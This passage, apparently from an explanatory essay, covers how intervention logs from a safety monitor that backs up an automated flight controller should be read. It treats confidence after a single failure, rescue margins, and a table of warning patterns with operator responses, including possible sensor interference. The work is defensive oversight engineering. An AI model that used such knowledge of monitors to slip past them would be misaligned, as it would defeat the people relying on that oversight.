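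The log also has to distinguish missed interventions from needless ones. Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence that the evidence could justify after a single failure. In one case, a monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing. Reviewers who knew which kind of failure it was needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain their confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as when the calculation ignored the difference. Under a weaker starting assumption, no number of correct decisions was enough. A log that doesn't record the kind of failure can therefore make a system look much safer than the evidence justifies.

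They also considered reviewers who doubt that successive decisions are independent. For these reviewers, a long run without failures at first justifies more confidence, but eventually less, because the conditions may merely have stayed easy.

Missed rescues should be so rare that engineers can learn little by waiting for them. The margin left after each rescue is more useful because it varies by degree, as battle damage does. If rescues usually stop the aircraft 12 metres above the floor, and that margin falls to 9 and then 6 metres over several months, engineers can act before any rescue fails.

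The operator should decide before service begins which patterns will stop flights, because grounding a fleet is expensive and there will be pressure to explain away each warning. The table is for a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 flight hours and ten expected rescues each week, and a layer that is supposed to miss one rescue in 100,000.

| Pattern | How to interpret it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One missed rescue | If the claim were true, the chance of this in a year would be about 0.5 percent. | Ground every aircraft with that version of the layer. |
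| 20 or more rescues in a week | Chance alone would produce this about one week in 300. The controller or its surroundings have probably changed. | Suspend flights until engineers find the cause. |
| No rescues in a week | The chance is less than one in 20,000. The monitor or the log may have stopped working. | Test both before the next flight. |
| Aircraft repeatedly stop lower than the layer predicted | The backup is weaker or slower than its designers assumed. | Suspend flights, then measure the backup again and widen the margin. |
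| Several rescues in the same place or weather | The controller may have a systematic fault there, or a sensor may be misreading. | Keep the fleet out of those conditions. |
| A rise in needless interventions | A sensor may be drifting, or someone may be interfering with it. | Stop the affected aircraft, or the fleet if several show the same rise. |
| Three rescues on one flight | The controller keeps returning to the same mistake. | Leave the backup in charge and land. |
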